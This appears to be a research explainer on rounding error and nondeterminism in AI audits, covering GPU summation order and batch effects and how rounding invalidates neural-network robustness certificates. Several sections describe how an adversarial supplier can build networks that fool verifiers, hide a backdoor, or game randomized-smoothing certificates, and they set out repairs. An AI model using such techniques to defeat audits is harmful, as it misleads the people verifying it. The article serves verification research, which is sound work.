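# Rounding error and nondeterminism in AI audits and verification

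## How computers round numbers and why repeated runs can differ

An AI audit checks a claim about an AI model, for example that small changes to a picture won't alter the model's answer, or that the model got 90% of the questions in a test right. Many of these checks compare numbers from one computer with numbers from another. But computers round nearly every number they work with, and in a long sum the rounding depends on the order of the additions. The same model, given the same input, can therefore return slightly different numbers on two chips, under two versions of a program, or at busy and quiet hours of the day. These differences usually go unnoticed, but an auditor who finds one has to decide whether it comes from rounding or from a more serious problem.

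The models in question are neural networks. A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or an encoding of some text. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and a large model has billions of them. The last layer outputs one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. An image classifier has a logit for each class and labels the picture with the class whose logit is largest. A language model has a logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

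### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most of these values as floating-point numbers, which are scientific notation in binary. Each has a sign, a fixed number of significant bits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an explainer from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a decimal version with three significant digits. In that format, 1,230 and 23.4 each fit exactly. Their sum, 1,253.4, needs five digits, so the machine keeps 1,250 and drops the remaining 3.4, which later steps in the calculation cannot recover.

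The number formats computers use differ in how many bits they keep. The significant bits and largest values below come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), and the decimal digits are a rough conversion.

| Format | Significant bits | Decimal digits, roughly | Largest value, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 16 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| float32 | 24 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
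| float16 | 11 | 3 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Other authors give 23, 10 and 7 bits for the last three formats because they count only the stored bits, as Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) do in *Hawkeye*. The first significant bit of an ordinary binary number is always 1, so the machine doesn't store it. The two 16-bit formats take half the memory of float32. Bfloat16 covers nearly the same range as float32 with less precision, while float16 has three more bits of precision than bfloat16 but a largest finite value of only 65,504.

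Badash and colleagues describe how a computer adds two floating-point numbers. It shifts the bits of the smaller number to the right until the exponents match, adds the two, shifts the result back into standard form, and rounds it to the nearest number the format can hold. If the exact result lies halfway between two such numbers, the usual rule picks the one whose last bit is 0.

Two short sums from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) show that the order of addition can change the result. The first is 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, computed in float64 from left to right. With 53 bits of precision, float64 can hold every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that point the numbers it can hold are 2 apart. So 2⁵³ + 1 falls midway between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 and has to be rounded. Szász and colleagues assume a machine that always rounds down, which gives 2⁵³, and the usual rule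 for ties gives the same result. Subtracting 2⁵³ then leaves 0. In the second sum, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the two large numbers cancel first, nothing needs rounding, and the answer is 1.

Each addition here followed the rules, and swapping the two numbers in any one of them would have changed nothing, since a + b equals b + a. But floating-point addition is not associative. The machine rounds at different points when it computes (a + b) + c and a + (b + c), so the two results can differ.

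The other sum, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, is computed in the same order in two different formats. Float32 has 24 significant bits, so the 1 is again lost to rounding and the result is 0. Float64 can represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, so the result is 1.

These examples are extreme because they mix huge numbers with tiny ones. Order also changes ordinary sums, but by less. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives), added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results, all very close to zero. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, found that shuffling a list of random float64 numbers changed the sum by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a million. The correctness tests for CP2K, a quantum-mechanical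 simulation program, accept errors of only 10⁻¹⁴, and shuffling 10,000 numbers changed the sum by two to three times that much. In AI, the inputs to a sum are often much less precise, with 8 significant bits instead of float64's 53.

### How a GPU adds up a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the resulting matrix is a sum of products, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ. In a language model, k is often in the thousands. The chip and its software together determine which of the many possible ways to group the additions is used.

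The chip is usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU, which has many cores working in parallel. The program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, is called a kernel. A typical kernel divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes all its sums. In an example from Thinking Machines, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 entries, divided into tiles of 128 by 128, uses 64 cores. The main version of NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has 132 active cores, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), so more than half of them would be idle. To use the idle cores, a kernel can split the sums themselves, a technique called split-K. One core adds up the first stretch of the k products, another core adds up the next, and a final step combines the partial sums. This is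 faster, but replacing one long chain of additions with several shorter ones changes the rounding.

In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked out which of these choices affect the result. The shape of the output tiles has no effect by itself, because each entry has its own running total whichever core computes it. Where the sum is split and how many products the hardware takes in with one instruction do affect the result. The format in which the kernel keeps its partial sums can also change the bits.

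Yang and colleagues used much the same method as the sum with 2⁵³ to find where cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library for matrix arithmetic, splits a sum into parts. They filled a row with zeros except for a large number, its negative and a very small number, then moved the large pair along the row one step at a time. While the pair shared a running total with the small number, rounding erased the small number and the result was zero. Once the pair was entirely in another part of the sum, it cancelled there, and the small number remained in the result. For one sum of 576 products on NVIDIA's GB300, the pattern of zero and nonzero results showed that the library split the sum into three parts of 192 products each.

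Software cannot control how a GPU adds and rounds numbers at the lowest level. NVIDIA's GPUs contain special circuits for matrix multiplication, called tensor cores, which add a fixed number of products at once and round only at the end. Khattak and Mikaitis measured how many by feeding the chips carefully chosen numbers. For 16-bit inputs and float32 output, the V100 adds 4 products at a time, the A100 adds 8, and the newer H100 and B200 add 16. With these inputs, the circuits do not follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. They line up all the products with the largest one and cut off the bits that fall outside a window, which is one bit wider on the H100 than on the A100.

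One extra bit of precision can be enough to change a result. Badash and colleagues give the example of multiplying the row (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by the column (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), which should give 0.002. They report 0 on an L40S, another NVIDIA GPU, and 0.0020 on an A100. This difference is somewhat puzzling, since Khattak and Mikaitis found that those two chips treat 16-bit inputs identically. By their description, both should lose the small products and return 0, while the H100, which has an extra bit, should return about 0.002. Perhaps the software grouped the terms differently in the two tests, which would also change the result.

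Above the level of a single instruction, software chooses the summation order by a rule. Cankaya explains that for given matrix dimensions and a given number format, the same version of a library always selects the same kernel, and therefore the same summation order.

### Three sources of difference

Repeated runs can still differ because of three separate problems, only one of which involves chance. People tend to call all three "nondeterminism".

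Run-to-run nondeterminism means that the same program gives different results with the same input, hardware and settings. The usual cause is atomic addition. Suppose 100 cores must each add a number to the same memory cell. Atomic addition guarantees that every number is added exactly once, but the numbers are added in the order they arrive. That order depends on factors such as the state of the memory caches, the clock speed and the chip's temperature. Ordinary processors have the same problem when several threads (strands of a program that run in parallel) share a sum and nothing fixes their order. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran one such sum ten times and got five different values, which agreed to 15 digits. When they fixed the order, all ten runs matched.

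Programmers can avoid this by adding numbers along a fixed tree, first within each thread, then within groups of threads, then across groups. This method is the default for sums in NVIDIA's CUB library, which also offers two alternatives. A looser setting permits atomic additions and is typically faster. A stricter setting sorts the numbers into bins by exponent before adding them, which also makes the result the same on different GPUs but takes 20 to 30% longer on large inputs.

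Atomic addition causes very little of the variation in language models, although people often blame it. Thinking Machines multiplied the same pair of bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. The forward pass of a language model, the run from input to logits, usually contains no atomic additions at all. Cankaya tested models from several families in vLLM and Transformers, two widely used programs for running them, and found true randomness only in certain kernels that unpack weights stored as integers. Training, however, also uses a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. In that pass, three of the four implementations of attention (the operation that relates the words of a text to one another) are nondeterministic by default, according to *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the popular machine-learning library PyTorch.

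The second problem is batch size, which Thinking Machines considers the main reason online language models give varying answers even when they always pick the token with the highest logit. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch to keep the GPU busy. More requests make a taller matrix, for which the library may select a different kernel or split the sums in different places. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of a matrix on its own, then multiplied the same row along with 2,047 others. The two results for that row differed, but each was the same every time the calculation was repeated. Nothing random happens on the server, but the results look random to users because they can't tell how many other people are connected.

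In Cankaya's tests, the results for a request depended on the number of other requests in the batch but not on their content. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results. Engineers can write batch-invariant kernels, which return the same bits for a request whatever the batch size, but these are often slower.

Results can also vary with the hardware and the software version. In its *cuBLAS* reference guide, NVIDIA guarantees bitwise identical results, equal in every stored bit, only within one version of its toolkit and on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores. Even then, the guarantee doesn't hold if a program runs several streams of work at once without certain precautions, or turns on faster routines that use atomic additions. PyTorch doesn't guarantee bitwise identical results across releases or platforms, or between two computations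 that are identical only mathematically.

A software update may change nothing or quite a lot. Cankaya compared versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform, on A100 GPUs and found identical values in all 29 layers sampled. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, the internal values of a model with 7 billion weights shifted by 1 to 5%. Two A100 cards from different cloud companies produced identical values, which suggests that small flaws in individual chips don't cause the differences.

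### When a small difference changes an answer

Even a shift of that size often doesn't change the answer, because the answer depends only on which logit is largest. If a classifier gives "cat" a logit of 9.1 and "dog" 4.3, an error in the third decimal place makes no difference. But a rounding error can change the answer when the top two logits are nearly equal. This happens near the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where they are exactly equal.

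Coarse formats make near-ties more common. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can only hold numbers that are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.02 and 20.05 both round to 20. If a different summation order had raised the lower one to 20.07, it would have rounded to 20.125 and become the higher of the two. A language model uses each token it produces as input for the next, so one changed token may change the rest of a long answer.

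Near-ties don't matter in two situations. First, Szász and colleagues built networks designed so that a tiny difference in arithmetic triggers a large change in behaviour. Second, an auditor who compares the stored bits rather than the answers will see every difference, including the harmless ones.

### The claims that auditors check

Rounding makes four kinds of claim about a model harder to verify: that someone carried out a computation as reported, that the weights in use are the right ones, that the model reached a certain score, and that it provably has some property.

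A customer who pays a company to run a model may suspect that the company is serving a smaller, cheaper one. An auditor could check by rerunning the computation and comparing the results, which is the check Badash and colleagues have in mind. If computers did exact arithmetic, any mismatch would mean an error or fraud. Because they round, honest runs can also differ, so the auditor has to set a tolerance, a numerical difference that counts as harmless, and a dishonest company may be able to keep its results within it. The alternative is to reproduce the result to the last bit. Badash and colleagues and Cankaya have both shown how to do this on an ordinary processor for some NVIDIA GPUs. According to Cankaya, the auditor then needs a record of the GPU model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at every step.

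Weight attestation is evidence that the weights in use are the ones an auditor examined. It is often a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one bit of the weights produces a different one. Rounding during a run doesn't change the stored file, so the hash stays the same, but two systems with matching weights may still return different outputs.

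An evaluation score, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly, depends on both the model and its deployment environment: the hardware, software versions, number format, batch size and summation order used to run it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size or the GPUs can alter a language model's responses enough to affect its accuracy.

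A neural network verifier is a software tool that tries to prove a property of a network, most often robustness. Given an input x\* and a distance ε, it tries to show that every input x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε gets the same label as x\*. If it succeeds, it issues a robustness certificate. Szász and colleagues use two standard terms to describe how far such a tool can be trusted. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and complete if the verifier reports the property whenever it holds. A program that only searches for a counterexample, and reports the network robust if it finds none, is complete because it can't find a counterexample when none exists. It isn't sound, because it can miss one that does exist.

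Soundness is the property that matters for safety, but it can be defined for two versions of a network. The mathematical model has real numbers for weights and adds them exactly. The deployed network rounds at every step, and the order of the steps depends on the deployment environment. A verifier is theoretically sound if every certificate it issues is true of the mathematical model, and practically sound if every certificate is true of the network as it runs on the deployed hardware and software. A verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

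## Robustness certificates refuted by rounding errors

Most neural network verifiers written by 2020 assumed that networks compute with exact real numbers. Users had occasionally found wrong results from two of them, Reluplex and MIPVerify, on large benchmarks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, made the first systematic search for such mistakes and found images that contradicted MIPVerify's certificates. Other researchers have since extended their results to more kinds of certificate. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, credits their paper as the first to show that rounding in a network can make a complete verifier's certificate false. Several well-known verifiers that Murray lists, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN, still assume exact arithmetic.

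### Robustness as an optimisation problem

Jia and Rinard worked with image classifiers. Suppose the network gives an image x₀ the label t. For any image x with logits y₁, y₂, and so on, define the margin

L(x) = yₜ − max yᵢ, taking the maximum over all classes i other than t.

The network labels x as t when L(x) is positive. It is robust at x₀ with bound ε if L(x) > 0 for every image x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

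One way to prove this is to find the smallest margin L\* among all those images. The network is robust at x₀ if L\* is positive; otherwise, the image with the smallest margin is a counterexample. There are far too many images to try one by one. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, which rewrites the task as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which every condition is a linear equation or inequality and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Jia and Rinard solved the resulting programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

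The weighted sums in a network are already linear. The difficulty is the function that follows them, usually the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which turns a number z into max(z, 0). MIPVerify first works out bounds l ≤ z ≤ u for the input of each ReLU. If l is at least 0, the output always equals the input, and if u is at most 0, the output is always 0. When z can have either sign, MIPVerify adds an unknown a that must be 0 or 1 and requires the output v to satisfy

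v ≥ z, v ≥ 0, v ≤ z − l(1 − a), v ≤ u·a.

The first and third conditions force v = z when a = 1, and the second and fourth force v = 0 when a = 0, so the four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. Each undecided ReLU adds a two-way choice for the solver, which can make large problems very slow to solve, so it is important to find tight values for l and u. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they found counterexamples at ε = 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images and certificates for all the rest.

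This method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. But Gurobi calculates in float64, while the networks Jia and Rinard tested ran in float32, and the two may add terms in different orders.

### Certificates with almost no margin

If L\* is 2, a rounding error of a millionth cannot refute the certificate. Rounding can refute it only when L\* is positive but smaller than the error. Jia and Rinard proved that inputs with such an L\* exist for any continuous network that is robust at some input of class t and gives some other input a different label.

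Let f(x) be the smallest margin for class t in the ε-neighbourhood of x. A small change in x changes f(x) only slightly, so f is continuous. It is positive at the robust input. It is negative at the input with the other label, because that input lies in its own neighbourhood and has a negative margin for class t. On the straight line from the first input to the second, f therefore takes every value in between, including values between 0 and E for any positive E, however small. At a point where f is between 0 and E, the network is robust, but its worst-case margin is less than E.

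A complete verifier must certify this input because the property holds in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard found such inputs by darkening ordinary test images until MIPVerify only just certified them.

They also checked how much rounding disturbs the logits by changing a single pixel of a certified image by up to a millionth. No ReLU switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the logits would have changed linearly, but the computed logits jumped irregularly. When the worst-case margin is small enough, one of these jumps can push it below zero. The pattern of errors also differed between implementations, so an image that refutes a certificate under one may not refute it under another.

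### The 82 refuted certificates

For the main experiment, Jia and Rinard trained one small network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both networks had two convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across the image, and two ordinary layers. Training had made them fairly robust, with 94.63% of MNIST images provably safe at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 images provably safe at ε = 2/255.

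The verifier was too slow for a large benchmark, so they sampled 32 certified images from each of the two datasets. They then ran each network with five mathematically equivalent implementations of convolution available in PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for NVIDIA GPUs, which gave 32 × 2 × 5 = 320 cases. A case counted as a refutation only if the second image lay within ε of the darkened one in both float32 and float64, and the implementation gave it a different label even though MIPVerify had certified that no such image existed.

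| Implementation of convolution | MNIST, refuted of 32 | CIFAR-10, refuted of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The refutations total 82, about a quarter of the cases. The Winograd method is faster than the others but makes larger rounding errors, and it produced 32 refutations out of a possible 64. Plain matrix multiplication on the same GPU produced 8. Both rows used the same weights and certificates and differed only in the program that carried out the convolutions.

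In 18 cases Jia and Rinard needed almost no search, because MIPVerify had supplied an image with a margin close to zero that the implementation already misclassified. They attributed the unsuccessful cases to solver time-outs, which left margins too wide, and to differences in arithmetic between the verifier and the implementation. The sample therefore probably contains more than 82 false certificates. This count isn't an estimate of how often certificates fail for ordinary photographs, because they deliberately darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it.

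### Why CROWN was harder to mislead

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, a method that gives up completeness for speed. Over the range from l to u, CROWN replaces each ReLU (or other activation function) with two straight lines, one on or above the function and one on or below it. For an undecided ReLU, the upper line can run from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). CROWN then works backwards through the layers, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of each weight, until it has a linear function of the input that never exceeds the true output. The minimum of a linear function over a neighbourhood has a simple formula, so no search is necessary. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

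The same construction gives a lower bound on a margin. If the bound is positive, the network is robust, but it may still be robust if the bound is negative, because approximating with straight lines loses some information.

Jia and Rinard ran CROWN on their MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the darkened versions, while MIPVerify certified every image in both sets. CROWN certified fewer because its bound lies somewhat below the true minimum, so it issues a certificate only when the true minimum is well above zero. On these images, this gap was much larger than the rounding error. It protected CROWN by luck, since no part of the calculation measured the rounding error.

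Jia and Rinard removed this protection by choosing the network as well as the input. They built a small network in which every ReLU was either always on or always off throughout the neighbourhood. CROWN's linear bound is exact for such ReLUs, so it had no slack. Verifiers also tend to multiply the weight matrices of consecutive layers together in advance when all the ReLUs between them are on, whereas the deployed network applies the layers one after another. The two calculations are mathematically equal but round differently, and Jia and Rinard set the deciding margin at around 10⁻⁷, low enough for the difference to matter. CROWN certified the network as robust, but they found counterexamples on all five implementations.

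A margin of 10⁻⁷ might look suspicious to an auditor, but the designer can multiply the outputs up to a normal-looking scale and spread the multiplication over several layers. Such an adversary is realistic when a buyer uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) fooled MIPVerify in a similar way, with more drastic results. Their network contained a sum that came to 1 or 0 depending on whether rounding erased a small term, and this value switched a whole part of the network on or off. MIPVerify certified the basic version in every setting they tried, with three different solvers, although much of the input range actually had the other label. They also showed that such a component could hide a backdoor in a larger network.

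### When rounding enlarges a certified radius

Some methods return a radius R instead of a yes or no for a given ε, and guarantee that the label stays the same for every input within that distance. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, pointed out that rounding errors in the calculation of R may make the reported radius too large. Unlike Jia and Rinard, they looked for counterexamples near unaltered test images.

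The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, which computes w·x + b and picks the class by the sign. Let δ be a change to the input, with its length ‖δ‖ measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. The new score is

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ.

The sign can flip only if w·δ is at least as large as |w·x + b| and points the other way. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is never more than ‖w‖‖δ‖. So the label is safe as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

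R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The radius R is the distance from x to the decision boundary. A change of length R in the direction of w, or directly against it, turns the inequality into an equality and reaches the boundary, so no larger radius would be correct.

To calculate R, the computer adds up the products in w·x, adds b, squares and sums the weights, takes a square root and divides, and it may round at each step. The error is worst when w·x and b are large and nearly cancel, as in the sums with 2⁵³ in the previous section. For example, take w = (1, 1), x = (2⁵³, 3) and b = −2⁵³. The exact score is 3, so the true radius is 3/√2, or about 2.12. But in float64, 2⁵³ + 3 falls halfway between two representable numbers and rounds up to 2⁵³ + 4, so the computed score is 4 and the computed radius is about 2.83. The input (2⁵³ − 2, 1.25) is about 2.66 away from x, which is inside the computed radius,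 but its score is negative.

The length of δ is also computed, so Jin and colleagues had to decide what counts as a refutation. In their weak threat model, an attack succeeds if the length computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic is no greater than the reported radius. In the strong model, an upper bound on the true length must be no greater than the radius. They tested the neural networks only in the weak model.

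| Classifier and source of the certificate | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, exact formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden unit, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units and only positive hidden weights, mixed-integer program | 60.76% | not tested |
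| Network with 100 hidden units and ordinary training, mixed-integer program | 15.83% | not tested |

All of these rates should have been zero. The figures for random classifiers are the levels that the success rate approached as the number of inputs grew towards 100, with 10,000 classifiers tested at each size. Jin and colleagues explain the 50% rate by noting that rounding makes the radius too large about as often as it makes it too small. An attack can only work when the radius is too large. They trained one digit classifier for each of the 45 pairs of digits. The attack worked at least once against 44 of these classifiers in the weak model and 11 in the strong model.

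For the networks, Jin and colleagues searched for an image that changed the label, then tested whether the verifier would certify a radius as large as the distance to that image. The rates are shares of the images for which the search succeeded. β-CROWN, a successor of CROWN, certified 53 of 2,078 radii, although a counterexample was known for each.

The weak-model rates overstate the practical danger. In one published example, the certified radius is 333.6087764918925 and the computed length of the image change is 333.6087764918924. The error would make no noticeable difference to a user who relied on that radius, because the true boundary is almost exactly at the certified distance. The drop in the success rate from about 50% to 5% in the strong model also suggests that most of the weak-model successes depended on rounding in the measurement of δ. Still, the strong-model cases are real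 refutations, some of them on unaltered test images.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives probabilistic certificates without looking inside the network. The user adds random normal noise to every pixel of an image, runs the network on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times, often 100,000. The label that comes up most often is the answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, with p above one half, the answer stays the same within a radius of

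R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p is 0.99, for example, R is about 2.33σ. Since the user can only estimate p from a sample, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.001.

The proof assumes that the noisy copies of one image look much like the noisy copies of a nearby image, so a network can't treat the two groups very differently. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this assumption can fail badly on a real computer. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the result, and some floating-point numbers can never result from adding noise to that particular value. The last bits of a noisy pixel therefore contain information about its original value.

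One example is a classifier whose input is a single pixel. It subtracts 210/255 from the input, adds 210/255 back, and outputs 1 if the result equals the input exactly and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always output 1. In floating-point arithmetic, it outputs 1 for practically every noisy copy of 210/255 but for only about 46% of the noisy copies of 0, so the majority output is 1 at 210/255 and 0 at 0. With σ = 0.5, the usual procedure certifies that the majority output stays the same within a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though it changes at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

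The traces left by rounding add up across an image's thousands of pixel values. For most pixel values, Voráček and Hein could find another value, at most 2/255 away, such that a noisy copy of the first had less than a 99% chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If half of them can be shifted this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original image could also have come from the shifted one is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million, which leaves almost none of the overlap that the proof needs.

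A classifier built to exploit rounding errors got a perfect certified score on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes. The standard procedure certified a radius of 3 for every image, but each had a wrongly labelled neighbour within a distance of 1. The classifier is useless in itself, since it only recognises the test images by their rounding traces. But a dishonest company could attach it to an ordinary network and obtain excellent certificates on any test set it knew in advance.

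Jin and colleagues had also reported attacks on randomized smoothing, with success rates of up to 21.11%. Voráček and Hein couldn't reproduce this result. They suspected that some of the supposed counterexamples were due to sampling error, because the attack tried many candidates and needed only a simple majority vote to count a label as changed. The original figures fit that explanation. When Jin and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100, the success rate fell from 21.11% to 4.79% with σ = 7 and from 8.81% to 0.38% with σ = 3. Rounding errors wouldn't shrink like that with a larger sample.

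### Certifying a slightly smaller radius

Many of these counterexamples lie at the very edge of the certified region, but Jia and Rinard rejected the proposal to verify the network for ε = 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. A verifier that uses floating point without tracking its rounding errors gives no bound on its total error, so nobody knows how much to subtract. Other researchers had seen MIPVerify return "not a number" for some networks they had pruned. A designer who can rescale the outputs can also enlarge the effect of rounding.

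Jin and colleagues gave a similar reply for radii. The error grows with the number of inputs and operations, so no single constant is safe for every model. They report that it is easy to construct a linear classifier with counterexamples even within R − 0.1. In one test with extreme values, the rounding error in R reached about 1,000, a minute fraction of the radius, which the formula puts above 10¹⁶ for the weights and inputs they chose. Reducing every radius by some percentage, rather than by a constant, would have covered this case.

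Cutting the certified radius by a set percentage does not fix every example. The one-pixel classifier of Voráček and Hein would need its radius cut by more than a third. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) report a case that no cut can fix. They examined an earlier certifier that calculates a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the difference between two logits can change as the input changes. For a network with extremely small weights, the correct bound was about 7 × 10⁻¹², but rounding turned it into exactly 0. A bound of 0 means that the difference never changes, so the certifier passes any input with a positive margin at every radius.

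The repair would probably work most of the time for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray searched for false certificates in three ordinarily trained float32 models and found none around the test images at the usual radii. But an auditor can't tell from a certificate whether an unfamiliar network has been tampered with.

### Directed rounding, intervals and quantised networks

A more reliable approach is to track the error during the calculation. Interval arithmetic does this by replacing each number with a lower and an upper limit. To add two intervals, the computer adds the lower limits and rounds down, then adds the upper limits and rounds up. Choosing the rounding direction this way is called directed rounding. To multiply two intervals, the computer finds the four products of their limits, then rounds the smallest down and the largest up. The exact answer always lies between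 the two resulting limits.

In the earlier example with the weights (1, 1), the sum 2⁵³ + 3 becomes the interval from 2⁵³ + 2 to 2⁵³ + 4. Subtracting 2⁵³ leaves a score between 2 and 4, so the radius lies between 1.41 and 2.83. The certifier reports the lower limit, 1.41, which is safe because it is less than the true radius of 2.12. Jin and colleagues proved that the lower limit is always safe if the original formula is correct in exact arithmetic. With this repair, the success rate of their attacks on random linear classifiers dropped to 0% in both threat models. They left the extension to neural networks for later work.

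Their theorem covers only the certifier's arithmetic. The network itself still rounds when it runs, so a certificate can be sound in theory but not in practice. To be sound in practice, the verifier must also bound the rounding inside the network. Jia and Rinard noted that some incomplete verifiers already did this for networks that calculate their sums directly. But the bounds depend on how the network calculates its sums, so switching to the Winograd method or to bfloat16 would invalidate the certificate or require a new analysis. Jia and Rinard therefore asked developers to list the implementations for which their certificates hold.

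Jia and Rinard thought directed rounding was also the most practical option for complete verifiers. The alternative is to give the solver exact fractions, which avoids rounding but is likely to be very slow. Every earlier step, such as calculating the bounds l and u, would also have to be exact. Even then, the result would apply only to a network that ran in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered this. Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions in their certifier, and it correctly did not issue a certificate in the example with the tiny weights.

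Voráček and Hein found a repair for randomized smoothing of images that can add little computing time. Pixels are already whole numbers from 0 to 255. Their procedure rounds the noisy pixels to whole numbers too, drawing them directly from a table of exactly calculated probabilities instead of adding floating-point noise. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when the same noise was reused for every image, and 31.7 seconds when fresh noise was drawn each time. For the ordinary networks they tested, the share of images certified at each radius hardly changed. For the misleading one-pixel classifier, the certified radius fell from 1.26 to 0.6, which is less than the distance to the counterexample.

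Rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate this proof, because smoothing works for any function. But the certificate applies only to the function that the auditor sampled. If a later change of GPU or batch size alters the network's outputs on the noisy copies, the estimate of p may no longer be right.

The last remedy is to quantise the network, so that its weights and activations can take only a limited set of evenly spaced values. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, then each product is a multiple of s₀s₁, and so is any sum of products. If s₀s₁ is also more than twice the largest error that any implementation makes, the computed sum is closer to the correct multiple than to any other, and rounding it to the nearest multiple removes the error. If s₀ and s₁ are both 1/16, the possible sums are 1/256 apart, or about 0.004, and rounding removes any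 error below 0.001. Different chips and summation orders then give the same result, and the verifier can work with exactly the values that the network will produce.

Binarised networks, whose weights and activations have only two possible values, are the extreme case of this idea, and Jia and Rinard describe their verification of these networks as sound and complete. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas wrote a mixed-integer program that follows the integer calculation bit by bit for networks that run on integer-only processors. The verifier has to examine the quantised network itself, because quantising changes the weights, and a certificate for the original floating-point network may not hold for the quantised one.

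## Why a proof about a network may not cover its deployed version

Directed rounding lets a verifier prove true statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds at nearly every step, and the proof does not account for the order of its operations. Szász and colleagues argue that better arithmetic inside the verifier cannot fix this mismatch, and claim that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of lacks practical soundness.

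### Two verification problems

Szász and colleagues write f for the theoretical network and r for the deployed one. For an input x, f(x) is a single list of logits. The deployed network may return different logits for the same x when the batch size, the GPU or the software version changes, so r(x) is the set of all lists of logits that the deployment environment could produce. If nothing in the environment can vary, the set has only one member, which usually still differs slightly from f(x).

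Suppose the network gives x\* the label t, and an auditor wants to know whether changing x\* by ε or less could change the label. This question has two possible meanings.

| | Theoretical network f | Deployed network r |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Exact | Rounded, in an order that may vary |
| Output for input x | One list of logits, f(x) | A set of possible lists, r(x) |
| What a verifier must prove | For every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε, class t has the largest logit in f(x) | For every such x that the machine can store, class t has the largest logit in every member of r(x) |

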